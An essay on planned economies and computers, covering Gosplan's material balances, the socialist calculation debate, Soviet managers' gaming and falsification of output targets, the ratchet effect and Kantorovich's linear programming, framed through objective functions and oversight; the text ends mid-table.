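# Computerized Socialist Planning and AI-Run Economies

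## Planned economies, cybernetics and the two problems of directing an optimizer

In a planned economy, a public authority decides most of what farms and factories produce and where the products go, rather than leaving these decisions to markets. The Soviet Union ran the best-known one from the late 1920s until shortly before its collapse in 1991. Since the 1950s, some socialists have argued that planners' main problem was a lack of computing power, and that computers could direct an economy for the benefit of its people better than officials or markets do. Soviet mathematicians and engineers worked out early versions of the idea, Chile's government tried one in the early 1970s, and recent progress in AI has revived interest in it.

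Planners must make an enormous number of linked decisions, such as how much steel to make, which factories get it, whether to build a bridge from steel or concrete, and how much of this year's output to put into new factories and equipment instead of consumption. In a market economy, firms and households respond to prices, and the national totals result from their separate choices.

### Balancing an economy by hand

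Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, used a method called material balances. A material balance is a two-sided account for a single product, in tons or metres and not in money. Linz, in *Material Balances*, gives the equation that planners had to satisfy for each product:

production + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

When a good runs short in a market, its price rises until buyers want less or sellers offer more. Gosplan changed the quantities instead. Each year it sent enterprises provisional output targets ("control figures"), and they replied with lists of the inputs they would need. The planners then tried to match the supply of each good to the demand for it.

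Much of the demand for coal or steel comes from other industries, so the planners relied on norms, the amount of an input that a factory uses per unit of output. They multiplied the norm by planned output to get the demand. Because industries supply each other, changing one target meant recalculating others. In an invented example, a ton of steel requires half a ton of coal, and a ton of coal requires a tenth of a ton of steel for rails and machinery. The leadership asks for 100 more tons of steel. That takes 50 more tons of coal, which takes 5 more tons of steel, which takes 2.5 more tons of coal, and so on in shrinking steps. A planner can follow the chain until the corrections are too small to matter, or solve two equations together. With *s* for the extra steel and *c* for the extra coal, *s* = 100 + 0.1*c* and *c* = 0.5*s*, so *s* is about 105 and *c* about 53.

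Kushnirsky (1982), who worked at a Gosplan research institute for almost fourteen years before emigrating, reports in *Soviet Planning* that Gosplan drew up more than 2,000 balances for the 1981 annual plan. A change in one balance forced changes in many others, and staff still did thousands of the calculations by hand. They kept the job manageable partly by grouping products together. For coal, the Council of Ministers approved a total and figures for particular coalfields, and Gosplan divided the coal by grade and quality only afterwards.

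With an input-output table, which shows how much of each product goes into one unit of every other product, planners could in principle make the whole chain of corrections at once. In 1972 and 1973 Gosplan had the ministries supply coefficients for such a table. The project largely failed on its own terms. According to Kushnirsky, this was because the ministries' institutes had derived the coefficients by working backwards from the output targets and supplies that the ministries hoped for, so the coefficients had to be recomputed whenever Gosplan changed a target.

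Wrong norms for how much material each unit of output required did more damage than slow calculation. According to Weitzman's *Material Balances Under Uncertainty*, planners usually had some reserves to draw on when factories needed more material than the plan allowed. Once those ran out, officials rationed the scarce material to the most important users, low-priority sectors went short, and some plants stood idle until a later plan corrected the imbalance. Weitzman attributes the errors mainly to the difficulty of describing complicated, constantly changing production with simple averages, a problem that faster calculation would not have helped much with.

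### Feedback

A plan of this sort is mostly prediction, since the planners try to get the numbers right before anyone acts. The alternative is to act, look at the result and correct, which engineers call feedback. In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organizations.

A household thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 and off when the sensor reads above. It works without a theory of the house or any information about open windows, but the sensor has to be in the right place. If the sensor is directly above a radiator, the thermostat will keep that spot at 20 degrees while the bedrooms stay cold. Delay can also make the temperature swing back and forth. If the radiators stay hot for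 half an hour after the boiler stops, the room gets too warm, then cools too far.

### The socialist calculation debate

Before cybernetics had a name, economists were arguing about whether something like a thermostat could run socialist industry. The argument began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Mises accepted that people in a socialist state could use money to trade consumer goods, and that the authorities might know exactly which goods people needed most. But he argued that the state would own all capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things. Because nobody would buy or sell them, they would have no market prices, and planners could not tell whether one method of production cost society more than another.

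Mises gave the example of a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. An investor in a market economy can add up both sides in money, while a socialist planner can count the hours and tons involved but has no common unit for adding them up.

Marxists proposed the hour of labour as the unit. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours of labour in total. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The second needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two are equal in labour accounting, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Mises also considered letting state-owned coal and iron syndicates charge each other for supplies, but rejected the idea because he thought no real price could form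 without separate owners.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, defended a scheme close to the one Mises had dismissed. The state owns industry, and consumers spend their incomes as they like. A central planning board sets a price for every input, at first more or less arbitrarily. Managers must take those prices as given, produce at the lowest cost they can, and set output at the level where one more unit would cost exactly what it sells for. The board then raises the price of any good in shortage and lowers the price of any good in surplus until supply and demand match.

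The Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a system of simultaneous equations describes the prices at which a socialist economy would balance. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected, as Lange later summarized them, that nobody could in practice solve thousands of such equations. Lange's answer was a board that never has to solve them. It corrects prices by trial and error, much as the thermostat corrects the temperature without a model of the house. The American economist Robert Heilbroner recalled that in the 1930s people felt Lange had decisively won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes this recollection in order to disagree with that verdict, and Heilbroner had decided by 1990 that Mises was right.

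Lange assumed, but did not prove, that the trial and error would converge. Jacek Kochanowicz, introducing the 1990 edition of Mises, also relates Hayek's objection that the board would need a great many controllers to check the managers' calculations, and that it was unclear what would motivate the managers or keep them from cheating.

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, then shifted the dispute to whether anyone could have the knowledge that planning requires. He wrote that if someone had all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, finding the best use of resources would be a problem "purely one of logic". But he argued that no one is ever in that position, because much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a certain machine is standing half idle,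 that a ship is about to sail with an empty hold, or that one worker's skills would do more good elsewhere. This knowledge is scattered among many people and changes daily. Statistics omit it because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek argued that prices get around this by letting people act on facts they never learn. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hardly any of these users know which event raised the price, and they don't need to.

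More than twenty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he could now answer Hayek and Robbins much more briefly than in his old essay, with "so what's the trouble?" An electronic computer, he said, would solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and a poor one, because it worked through slow swings in real production and imposed gains and losses on people along the way.

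Later writers tend to quote those lines alone, and the rest of the essay is more careful. Lange thought that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, or that a big enough machine might cost too much. He expected the socialist countries to go on distributing consumer goods through markets, with the computer making forecasts that actual sales would then have to confirm. Where he thought computers indispensable was long-term investment. Today's prices are a bad guide there because the investment itself will change incomes, techniques and wants. (Building a television industry, he noted, creates the demand for television sets.)

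Even so, Lange's 1967 essay does not answer Hayek's 1945 argument. Lange treats the objection as a matter of how many equations a planner must solve, but Hayek had by then conceded the point about equations and asked where anyone would get the figures to put into them. They disagree about whether the data exist in a form that a planner could collect, and even a computer a million times faster would not resolve that. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela make this point against present-day claims that AI settles the debate, in a 2023 article discussed on the economics blog Conversable Economist. In summarizing the position associated with Hayek, the blog adds the stronger claim that firms do not know their costs, and consumers do not know what they will choose, until they actually produce and buy.

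Lange's 1936 scheme arguably answers Hayek better than his later, computerized one. In the 1936 scheme, a manager who knew about an idle machine would act on that knowledge, and the board would see the effect as a change in supply without needing to know about the machine itself. Once a computer does the trial and error internally, the board no longer learns from managers' actions in this way, so someone has to include the machine in the equations.

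Hayek's own case is also weak on how much economic knowledge resists recording, an empirical question that his 1945 essay answers only by assertion. Someone could enter an idle machine or a ship's empty hold in a database, for example. His position seems strongest for facts that nobody has noticed yet or that people have reason to keep to themselves.

### Objective functions, Goodhart's law and oversight

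Even with the data problem solved, planners would need a given set of preferences, which was also on Hayek's list of assumptions. Lange gives this only half a sentence, saying that planning can begin after someone sets up an objective function, such as the greatest increase in national income over some period. An objective function is a formula that scores each possible outcome. An optimizer is any system, human or machine, that searches for the action with the highest score. With an objective function and a list of constraints, a computer can also calculate "shadow prices", which show how much the best attainable score would rise with one more unit of a scarce resource. These prices might supply the common unit that Mises thought only a market could provide, but both they and the plan depend on having a good objective function.

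Imagine a town council that wants its residents to eat well and pays a bakery a fixed sum per loaf. The objective function is now the number of loaves. To make more of them, the baker shrinks the loaves, buys cheaper flour and stops baking rye bread because it takes too long. Output doubles, but the residents eat worse. The baker has not lied or broken the contract. If the council switches to paying by weight, it will probably get heavy, wet bread.

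Before the contract, the loaf count was a decent sign of how well the town ate, because nobody had a reason to change what a loaf was. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Computer scientists call the baker's response specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. Both arise from the specification problem, the difficulty of stating a goal so that a system that pursues it well does what people wanted.

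The council also has to find out what the bakery is doing and be able to change it in time, which a better-worded contract would not solve. If the baker keeps the tally and the council sees only a monthly total, it may not learn of a problem until residents complain. If the town's other bakery has closed by then, cancelling the contract would leave the town without bread. This is the oversight problem, the difficulty of seeing what an optimizing system is doing and of correcting or stopping it in time. Good oversight can make up for a crude goal, since a councillor who eats the bread every morning and can rewrite the terms by noon does not need a perfect contract. Researchers in AI alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend, work on both problems.

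Four questions bring them out in any scheme for directing an economy:

- What was the system to pursue?
- Who chose that goal?
- Who supplied the data?
- Who could correct the system or stop it?

Soviet planning in the 1930s was messier than the phrase "central planning" suggests. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003), which draws on formerly secret government and ministry files, found that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set an investment budget and a few broad totals, such as the gross output of heavy industry, grain collections and freight transport. It rarely set goals for particular products. That work fell largely to Gosplan, which had about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s. They settled the figures by bargaining with the ministries. The ministries depended on information from their own branches and enterprises, whose managers had reasons to distort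 it.

Soviet officials often corrected their plans. Markevich and Gregory cite the economist Eugene Zaleski, who concluded from published plans and results that the Soviet economy was not really planned at all, because party and state officials kept reallocating resources case by case after adopting the plan. According to Linz, when a good ran short, planners left its price unchanged and cut deliveries to low-priority sectors, typically those that served consumers.

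## Soviet output targets and how managers met them

Soviet ministries and local authorities divided their own quotas among the enterprises below them, and the annual plan reached each factory as a short list of numbers for the director to hit. According to Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010), the quota in industry, construction and transport was usually the ruble value of output at fixed plan prices. For food and timber, it was a weight or a volume.

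A Soviet factory director who missed the monthly output target by even one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in a few cases up to 200 percent. These figures come from Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with former Soviet citizens and on published Soviet materials. Other members of the management team shared the bonus, and repeated failure could damage a career. So a director at 97 percent of the target near the end of the month had a strong incentive to find the last 3 percent somehow.

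### Tons, pieces and rubles

Suppose a factory makes small pans and large pots on the same machines, which can run for 600 hours a month. In an hour it can make 20 half-kilogram pans or 5 four-kilogram pots. Its customers want 6,000 pans and 1,500 pots, which would take all 600 hours. That mix comes to 7,500 pieces or 9 tons, and planners who want it could reasonably set the target at either figure.

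| | Pans | Pots | Pieces | Tons | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What customers want | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 9 | 600 |
| Quickest way to 9 tons | 0 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 9 | 450 |
| Quickest way to 7,500 pieces | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 | 3.75 | 375 |

With a target in tons, the director makes only pots and reaches 100 percent with 150 hours to spare. With a target in pieces, the director makes only pans. (Thicker pots or thinner pans would help too.)

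A target in rubles can still favor one product over another, even though planners can give pans and pots different prices. If a pan counts for 1 ruble and a pot for 5, and an hour's work produces 20 rubles' worth of pans or 25 rubles' worth of pots, the director goes back to making pots. Gross value of output also included the cost of the materials the factory bought, so a more expensive metal raised the figure even if the pot was no better.

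People usually illustrate this point with a story about a nail factory that made tiny nails when its target was set by number and one giant nail when it was set by weight. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which contributors to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange date to 1954. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. *Newsweek* reported a less extreme version as fact in 1957, but the contributors found no firm evidence that the story was based on a real factory.

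Books contain better examples. One factory avoided switching to an improved model of chemical equipment because the new model was lighter and planners measured the factory's output by weight. A shoe factory made 100,000 pairs for young boys instead of the men's shoes that people needed more, because it could make more pairs of small shoes from its allotment of leather.

### Interviews and archives

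Berliner's informants described managers who hoarded materials, labour and spare capacity, rushed to meet quotas at the end of each period, and favoured products that were easy to make. Managers also employed agents called *tolkachi*, or pushers, who used personal connections to obtain supplies. The informants said that managers frequently "borrowed" output from the following month in their reports, but that few risked "taking a figure out of the air", which was a great crime.

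Emigrants interviewed by later researchers also described many small lies and few big ones. Harrison had reason to doubt this, since the Soviet authorities let only low-level personnel emigrate and many of them knew of fraud only at second hand. He turned to two sets of formerly secret records. The first contains summaries of 59 of the 160 trials held between October 1946 and June 1947, after a decree against false reporting. The second contains 101 investigations from 1943 to 1962 by the Communist Party's control commission, which policed the conduct of party members. The investigators upheld the allegations in 88 of these cases.

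The frauds in these files were large. Where the records give a figure, false claims averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. Losses averaged about 125,000 rubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party cases. The average monthly wage rose from about 570 rubles to 1,000 during this period.

This doesn't show that the typical fraud was large, because the files include only detected frauds, and officials probably picked out the more serious ones. Harrison thinks small frauds were very numerous and mostly went unreported. That seems likely, but he infers it partly from research on how people cheat in other settings, such as scientific fraud.

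Some of the frauds consisted only of reporting output before it was finished. In August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled the month's plan, which it finished on 15 September. At the end of September it reported 100.3 percent of that month's plan with 44 percent still to do, and it caught up in mid-October. The provincial party secretary knew and told the director to make up the shortfall quietly. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and the workers, who knew they hadn't earned it, grumbled.

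Other frauds left people with nothing usable. In the last days of 1960, the leaders of the same city accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plastering, water and heating, and some had no roof. The leaders had done this before, and had shared a million-ruble bonus for the 1959 plan.

A supplier could rarely deceive a buyer who was waiting for the goods, so most frauds depended on the buyer keeping quiet. Local party officials often helped, because their own promotions depended on the enterprises below them fulfilling their plans. Anyone who complained risked retaliation from colleagues and bosses. The control commission could act but usually preferred not to. About four in five of the cases it upheld ended in reassignment or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven.

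Harrison's explanation is that experienced managers were scarce, and that superiors often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken a rule to help the factory or himself. Punishing a manager for missing an impossible target could also mean admitting that the target was impossible. Many of the people who could correct false reports had some interest in leaving them alone.

### The ratchet effect

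Managers who invented output usually claimed just enough to meet the plan. In the 16 party cases where Harrison found a figure, the lowest claim was exactly 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent, despite generous rewards for exceeding it. One reason is the ratchet effect. Planners used each year's output as a starting point for the next year's target, so reporting more output led to a harder target.

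*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who weighs a bigger bonus today against higher targets in later years. Suppose, for example, that the manager earns 10 rubles for each ton above the target and loses 10 for each ton below it. Planners move next year's target by half the gap between this year's output and this year's target.

If the manager produces one extra ton this year and then returns to normal output, the extra ton earns 10 rubles. Next year's target is half a ton higher than it would have been, which costs 5 rubles. The year after, it is a quarter of a ton higher, which costs 2.50, and so on. These losses eventually add up to 10 rubles, so a manager who cares equally about every year gains nothing from the extra ton.

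Most people care somewhat less about later years. Let *b* be the bonus per ton, *λ* the share of the gap that planners pass on to the next target, and *r* the rate at which the manager discounts each later year. One extra ton is then worth:

*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, this comes to about 1.67 rubles instead of 10. A manager who expects to change jobs soon might discount the future at 50 percent a year, which makes the extra ton worth 5 rubles. The result is worse if targets only rise, as Grigoriadis describes them in a university lecture. The extra ton then costs the manager 5 rubles in every later year, which wipes out the gain after two years.

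A productive factory can gain by appearing unproductive, because planners who learn that it is productive will want to use that information to raise its target. Planners could remove this incentive by promising not to raise the target, if managers believed them. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners usually made no such commitment.

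The effect doesn't always hold output down. Keren, Miller and Thornton found in *The Ratchet* that under the standard Soviet bonus scheme, a manager sometimes does best by producing at full capacity, though typically this is not the case.

In 1971 Soviet planners introduced a cleverer bonus formula, which Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analyses. The planners first propose a target and a bonus, say 100 tons and 1,000 rubles. The enterprise then chooses its own target, and its planned bonus rises by 10 rubles for each ton that it adds. Each ton produced above the chosen target earns only 7 rubles, and each ton short of it costs 13. Suppose the manager knows that the factory can make 120 tons:

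- Promising 120 tons and making 120 earns 1,200 rubles.
- Promising 100 tons and making 120 earns 1,140 rubles.
- Promising 140 tons and making 120 also earns 1,140 rubles.

Under this scheme, a manager who thinks only about the current plan earns the largest bonus by forecasting truthfully. Weitzman liked the design but noted that it did not remove the ratchet, because planners could still base later proposals on recent results. The planners meant to fix the numbers for five years at a time, which would have delayed the penalty for good results. Weitzman also took the mix of products as given, so his analysis does not address the problem at the pot factory, where the director could forecast tonnage perfectly and still make no pans.

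### Why better indicators didn't solve the problem

Soviet leaders knew that output was a poor measure. According to Domar's *On the Optimal Compensation of a Socialist Manager* (1972), Premier Alexei Kosygin announced in 1965 that a sales target would replace the output target and that profits would count for more. Weitzman wrote that by the mid-1970s the main indicators were the value of output, the profit rate and labour productivity.

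Sales can be faked, although a sales target should stop factories from making things that nobody will take. Harrison describes a case from years before Kosygin's reform. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, which the farms were supposedly storing until spring. The state procurement office paid them 340 rubles a ton. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The records showed that the farms had sold 2,000 tons and that the procurement office had bought and resold them at the planned margin. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went hungry.

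Managers could fake productivity too. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it hadn't declared, which made the declared equipment look more productive. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan did the same with undeclared fields.

Separate targets for pans and pots would fix the invented example, but a real factory may make hundreds of sizes and grades. To set a target for each one, planners need to know how much of it the factory can produce, and they would have to get most of those figures from the factory. More detailed targets therefore give the manager more numbers to misreport and less freedom to adapt when supplies fail to arrive.

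### Did the rule-breaking help?

Some of the managers' rule-breaking probably helped production. A factory with a hidden stock of steel could keep working when a delivery failed, and a *tolkach* (an informal supply agent) could find a missing part faster than the ministry could. The Chelyabinsk tank factory eventually completed its plans, so its false reports may have done less harm than punishing the director would have.

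Harrison makes a stronger version of this argument about the Riazan affair. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, made ambitious promises. Officials then reported huge increases by slaughtering livestock in large numbers, counting the same meat more than once and including future deliveries. The scheme collapsed, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that lying was better than obeying, because meeting the target more honestly would have required even more slaughter and left consumers worse off in the long run.

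But this defends cheating only against a bad plan. It also leaves the planners with false information for the next one.

The sociologist Vivek Chibber, himself a socialist, says that managers who couldn't get parts through the plan made private arrangements with other suppliers. He says each arrangement created a new shortage, because the plan had assigned those parts elsewhere. Jacobin published the interview in May 2026 as *Socialism Has a Future. Central Planning Doesn’t*, and the transcript is titled *Why Soviet-Style Planning Fails*.

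### Chibber's case against central planning

Chibber's main argument starts with a car factory that reports a capacity of 1,000 cars a year. The planners ask for 1,050. Steel and ball bearings arrive late, so the factory can make only 800, and the manager faces punishment for a failure that was largely the planners' fault. Next time the manager reports a capacity of 600. The planners have learned to expect underreporting, so they guess that the real figure is 800 and order 900. Each side now tries to outguess the other, and the plan has little connection with what the factory can do.

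He accepts that modern computers could handle the calculations, and says socialists could be much more hopeful about planning if calculation had been the only problem. But he doesn't think supercomputers or AI can fix a plan built on false reports, and he expects managers to keep lying as long as planners hold them responsible for things they can't control. He thinks Stalin's terror and Russian poverty made the problem worse but weren't its root cause, since suppliers in rich democracies also have fires, illnesses and defective batches.

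Planners also couldn't simply close the factories that failed, because the workers would reasonably blame them for the missing inputs. It was easier to give the factory more money and ask it to do better next time. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. Chibber favours market socialism, in which the state plans only some sectors, such as power generation, where there is more time to adjust. Diogo Costa objects in FEE's *The socialist who knew too much* (2026) that a state that directs investment by political criteria will still find it hard to let favoured firms fail.

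One objection from the left is that planned economies performed adequately until the 1970s, which is hard to explain if the flaw is intrinsic. URPE's *Information Problem Reconstructed* (2026) cites the economist John Roemer, who blames their later stagnation on a failure to innovate. Chibber's partial answer is that planners who know managers are lying can add a few percent to whatever figure they receive, which keeps an economy growing slowly with old technology until a shock like the 1970s oil crisis. This fits the later decades better than the early ones, when Soviet industry grew fast. False reports may do less damage while an economy is mainly building more of the same plants than they do once growth depends on new products and methods.

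Chibber's case against computers also depends on planners having to get their figures from managers. If planners could measure stocks and machine time directly, managers would find it harder to lie, which was part of the appeal of OGAS, a proposed Soviet national computer network. But direct measurement wouldn't have been enough in Chelyabinsk, where officials accepted apartment blocks without roofs, a defect they could have seen for themselves.

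## Kantorovich's optimal plan and the dispute over what to maximize

Even with honest reports from every factory, planners would have to choose among an enormous number of possible plans. In the late 1930s, while working on a question about plywood, the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a practical way to pick the best one.

Engineers from the laboratory of the Plywood Trust brought Kantorovich a production problem in 1938, according to *Programming the USSR* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020), though Gardner (1990) dates this to 1937. The trust had eight machines that peeled five kinds of wood into thin sheets, at speeds that depended on both the machine and the wood. It wanted the largest possible output, with the five kinds making up 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 percent of the total.

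Kantorovich described his solution in a 1939 booklet, which appeared in English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960). The textbook approach would have required solving about a billion systems of equations, but his method took only a few hours by hand for problems of this kind. It raised output by 5 percent, at no extra cost, compared with having every machine divide its work among the five woods in the required proportions. The gain was modest because the machines were so alike.

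Mathematicians now call this kind of problem linear programming. It means maximizing or minimizing a quantity when everything is proportional, so running a machine twice as long makes twice as many parts and uses twice as much material. Kantorovich listed many other uses, including cutting boards with less waste, matching fuels to boilers and deciding which crops to sow where.

### Two machines and two parts

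Suppose a workshop makes pumps, each from one casing and one cover. Machine A can make 8 casings or 8 covers an hour. Machine B can make 4 casings or 12 covers. Both run for 8 hours a day. If *a* and *b* are the hours that A and B spend on casings, the day's output is:

casings = 8*a* + 4*b*

covers = 8(8 − *a*) + 12(8 − *b*)

The objective is to complete as many pumps as possible. The constraints are that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 8, and that the workshop makes as many casings as covers. Setting the two lines equal gives *a* + *b* = 10, and the number of pumps is then 40 + 4*a*, which is largest when *a* is 8 and *b* is 2. Machine A makes casings all day, machine B spends 2 hours on casings and 6 on covers, and the workshop completes 72 pumps. If each machine made equal numbers of both parts, the workshop would complete only 56.

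If A could run for one more hour, it would make 8 more casings, and B could move half an hour from casings to covers, making 2 fewer casings and 6 more covers. The workshop would complete 6 more pumps, so the shadow price of an hour on A is 6 pumps. An extra hour on B would add only 3. The parts have shadow prices too. Supplying one spare casing to somebody else reduces the workshop's output by three quarters of a pump, and supplying a spare cover reduces it by one quarter.

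A manager who knows these numbers can make many decisions without recalculating the plan. Overtime on A is worth paying for if it costs less than the value of 6 pumps. If both machines break down, the mechanic should repair A first. If a neighbouring factory offers two covers for a casing, the offer is too low, since a casing is worth three. Kantorovich pointed out that when two factories value the same parts at different ratios, both can gain by swapping work.

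The shadow prices determine only part of the plan. They show that A should never make covers, because an hour's covers are worth 2 pumps and an hour's casings 6. But an hour on B is worth 3 pumps whichever part it makes, so B's operator can't tell from the prices when to switch. Someone still has to calculate that B should spend 2 hours on casings and 6 on covers. The prices also hold only for fairly small changes. Once A runs for more than 12 hours a day, another hour on it adds 4 pumps instead of 6.

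Kantorovich found the plan by working out a price for each part. He guessed the prices, gave each machine the job with the highest value at those prices, raised the price of whichever part came out in the smallest quantity, and tried again. Lange's planning board was supposed to adjust real prices for real factories in much the same way, but Kantorovich needed only a table of figures. Van de Panne and Rahnama, in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, showed that his procedure is equivalent to a version of the simplex method, which later made the American mathematician George Dantzig famous.

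### A goal settled in advance

A pump needs one casing and one cover, so nobody in the workshop had to decide which mattered more. The Plywood Trust's percentages had the same effect, because they allowed five products to be counted as one. Kantorovich took such proportions as given. He wrote that a Soviet enterprise had to keep to the mix of products set by the state, whereas a capitalist would make whatever paid best.

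Fixed proportions would also have worked at the invented pot factory, where targets in tons or pieces led the director to make only pots or only pans. If planners require four pans for every pot and ask for as much as possible, the factory makes the mix its customers want, but the planners first have to know that ratio. Where the state had not assigned a mix, Kantorovich suggested maximizing the ruble value of output, which means that whoever sets the prices also sets the goal.

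His method could reveal waste that did not show up in plan targets. In one of his examples, three excavators have to do three kinds of digging. A poor assignment takes 322 hours and the best one takes 282, even though every machine is busy and meets its hourly norm in both cases. Kantorovich noted that none of the usual indicators would have shown anything wrong with the poor assignment.

Some critics told Kantorovich that factories wouldn't have the data he needed. He answered that any well-run enterprise already needed the same figures to set wages and make ordinary plans. Others said the figures were often rough. He replied that the larger of two eggs may be rotten, but that someone who picks the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 is very unlikely to have chosen badly.

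This is a reasonable answer to random errors, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't help if most managers understate what their machines can do, and Soviet managers had good reason to. Katsenelinboigen (1986), who had taken part in the optimal planning movement for fifteen years, concedes in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* that its supporters simply assumed enterprises would report their capacities fully and accurately. A group under A. Ya. Lerner tried to design incentives for truthful reporting, but Lerner lost his job after saying that he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and the work went little further.

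### From the workshop to the country

In 1942 Kantorovich wrote a longer and less mathematical account that treated the whole economy as one such problem, with the aim of getting the most output from the available resources and techniques. Solving it would give shadow prices for steel, land and electricity, which planners could use to compare investments. Mises had thought such comparisons impossible without a market for capital goods.

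A friend sent the work to Gosplan. Kantorovich later recalled that at a meeting there, the statistician Boris Yastremskii told him that "the fascist Pareto" also talked about an optimum. In 1944 the head of Gosplan's statistical agency wrote that Gosplan could make no practical use of Kantorovich's suggestions. People around Kantorovich thought it dangerous to continue, and he put the work aside for about ten years.

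After Stalin died in 1953, the vice-rector of Leningrad University wrote to the Soviet premier on Kantorovich's behalf, promising that his methods would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 percent. That was far more than any gain Kantorovich had calculated in the 1939 booklet. Two Gosplan economists who had already opposed him during the war wrote the reply. According to Boldyrev and Düppe, the Gosplan economists accepted his methods for planning transport and cutting materials within a province or an industry, but not for the national plan. They thought a national calculation would be un-Marxist and would take far too much information and computing power.

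### Were shadow prices un-Marxist?

Official Soviet economics followed Marx in holding that only labour creates value, and shadow prices don't obviously fit that theory. In the pump workshop, an hour on machine A is worth twice as much as an hour on machine B, even if the same worker could run either. In a national plan, any scarce field or mine would have a shadow price, however little labour had gone into it. Gosplan's economists also objected that Kantorovich's way of ranking investments looked too much like ranking them by profit.

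In *The Best Use of Economic Resources*, the version of his wartime work that he finally published in 1959, Kantorovich took care to call shadow prices "objectively determined valuations", and he argued that they agreed with Marx. Marx had measured value by socially necessary labour time, which is a norm for society as a whole rather than the hours a particular factory uses, but he had never explained how to calculate it. Kantorovich answered that an optimal plan provides the calculation, and that only a socialist country could carry it out for an entire economy.

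This argument works best if the goal of the plan is to save labour. Viktor Novozhilov, an economist from Leningrad, proposed a model in which planners fix the quantities of final goods and then look for the way of making them that takes the least total labour. Every shadow price is then a number of hours, and a machine is worth the labour that one more machine like it would save. Katsenelinboigen thinks the model's Marxist look came with a serious drawback. To add an engineer's hours to a porter's, planners must already know how many hours of one equal an hour of the other, and he saw no sound way to convert them.

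At a large conference in 1960, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defended Kantorovich by arguing that all problems of finding a maximum use similar mathematics, so a formal likeness to Western economics didn't make the theory any less Marxist. In 1964, when Kantorovich was up for the Lenin Prize, two critics wrote to the newspaper *Izvestia* that any theory treating land or equipment as a source of value alongside labour contradicts economic reality. The committee had already turned him down twice. He received the prize in 1965, together with Novozhilov and the statistician Vasily Nemchinov, and was a joint winner of the Nobel prize in economics ten years later.

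It is hard to tell how much of the resistance was really about Marx. Boldyrev and Düppe see it partly as an effort by political economists to defend their position as the accepted authorities on the planned economy against mathematicians. Katsenelinboigen doubts that ideology was a serious obstacle. He argues that Marx and Lenin wrote so much that a scholar could find a passage to support almost any view, and that Soviet leaders were cynical enough to accept one when it suited them. Events after 1965 seem to support him. Kantorovich's work had by then received the state's highest scientific honour, but Gosplan still did not use it to draw up the national plan.

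### What should a country maximize?

The Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow in 1963. Under its first director, Nikolai Fedorenko, its researchers developed a programme called the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE. Ericson (2018), in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE*, describes a plan for "indirect centralization". The centre would calculate an optimal plan and its shadow prices. Enterprises would then use those prices and the profit they could earn to make many of their own decisions, within limits the state set and monitored.

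Kantorovich thought the institute's expectations were exaggerated, according to his son-in-law. One difficulty was deciding what to maximize. A pump requires parts in fixed proportions, so a factory can maximize the number of complete sets it makes, but a country's output has no natural proportions. The researchers therefore needed an objective function for the whole economy, which they called a criterion of optimality.

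The choice of what to maximize affects the shadow prices as well as the plan. For example, an imaginary country has 90 tons of steel and 80 weeks of labour. A tractor needs 3 tons of steel and 1 week of labour, and a batch of refrigerators needs 1 ton and 2 weeks.

| Points for a tractor | Points for a batch of refrigerators | Best plan | Value of one more ton of steel | Value of one more week of labour |
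|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 30 tractors | 2 points | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 batches | 0 | 2 points |

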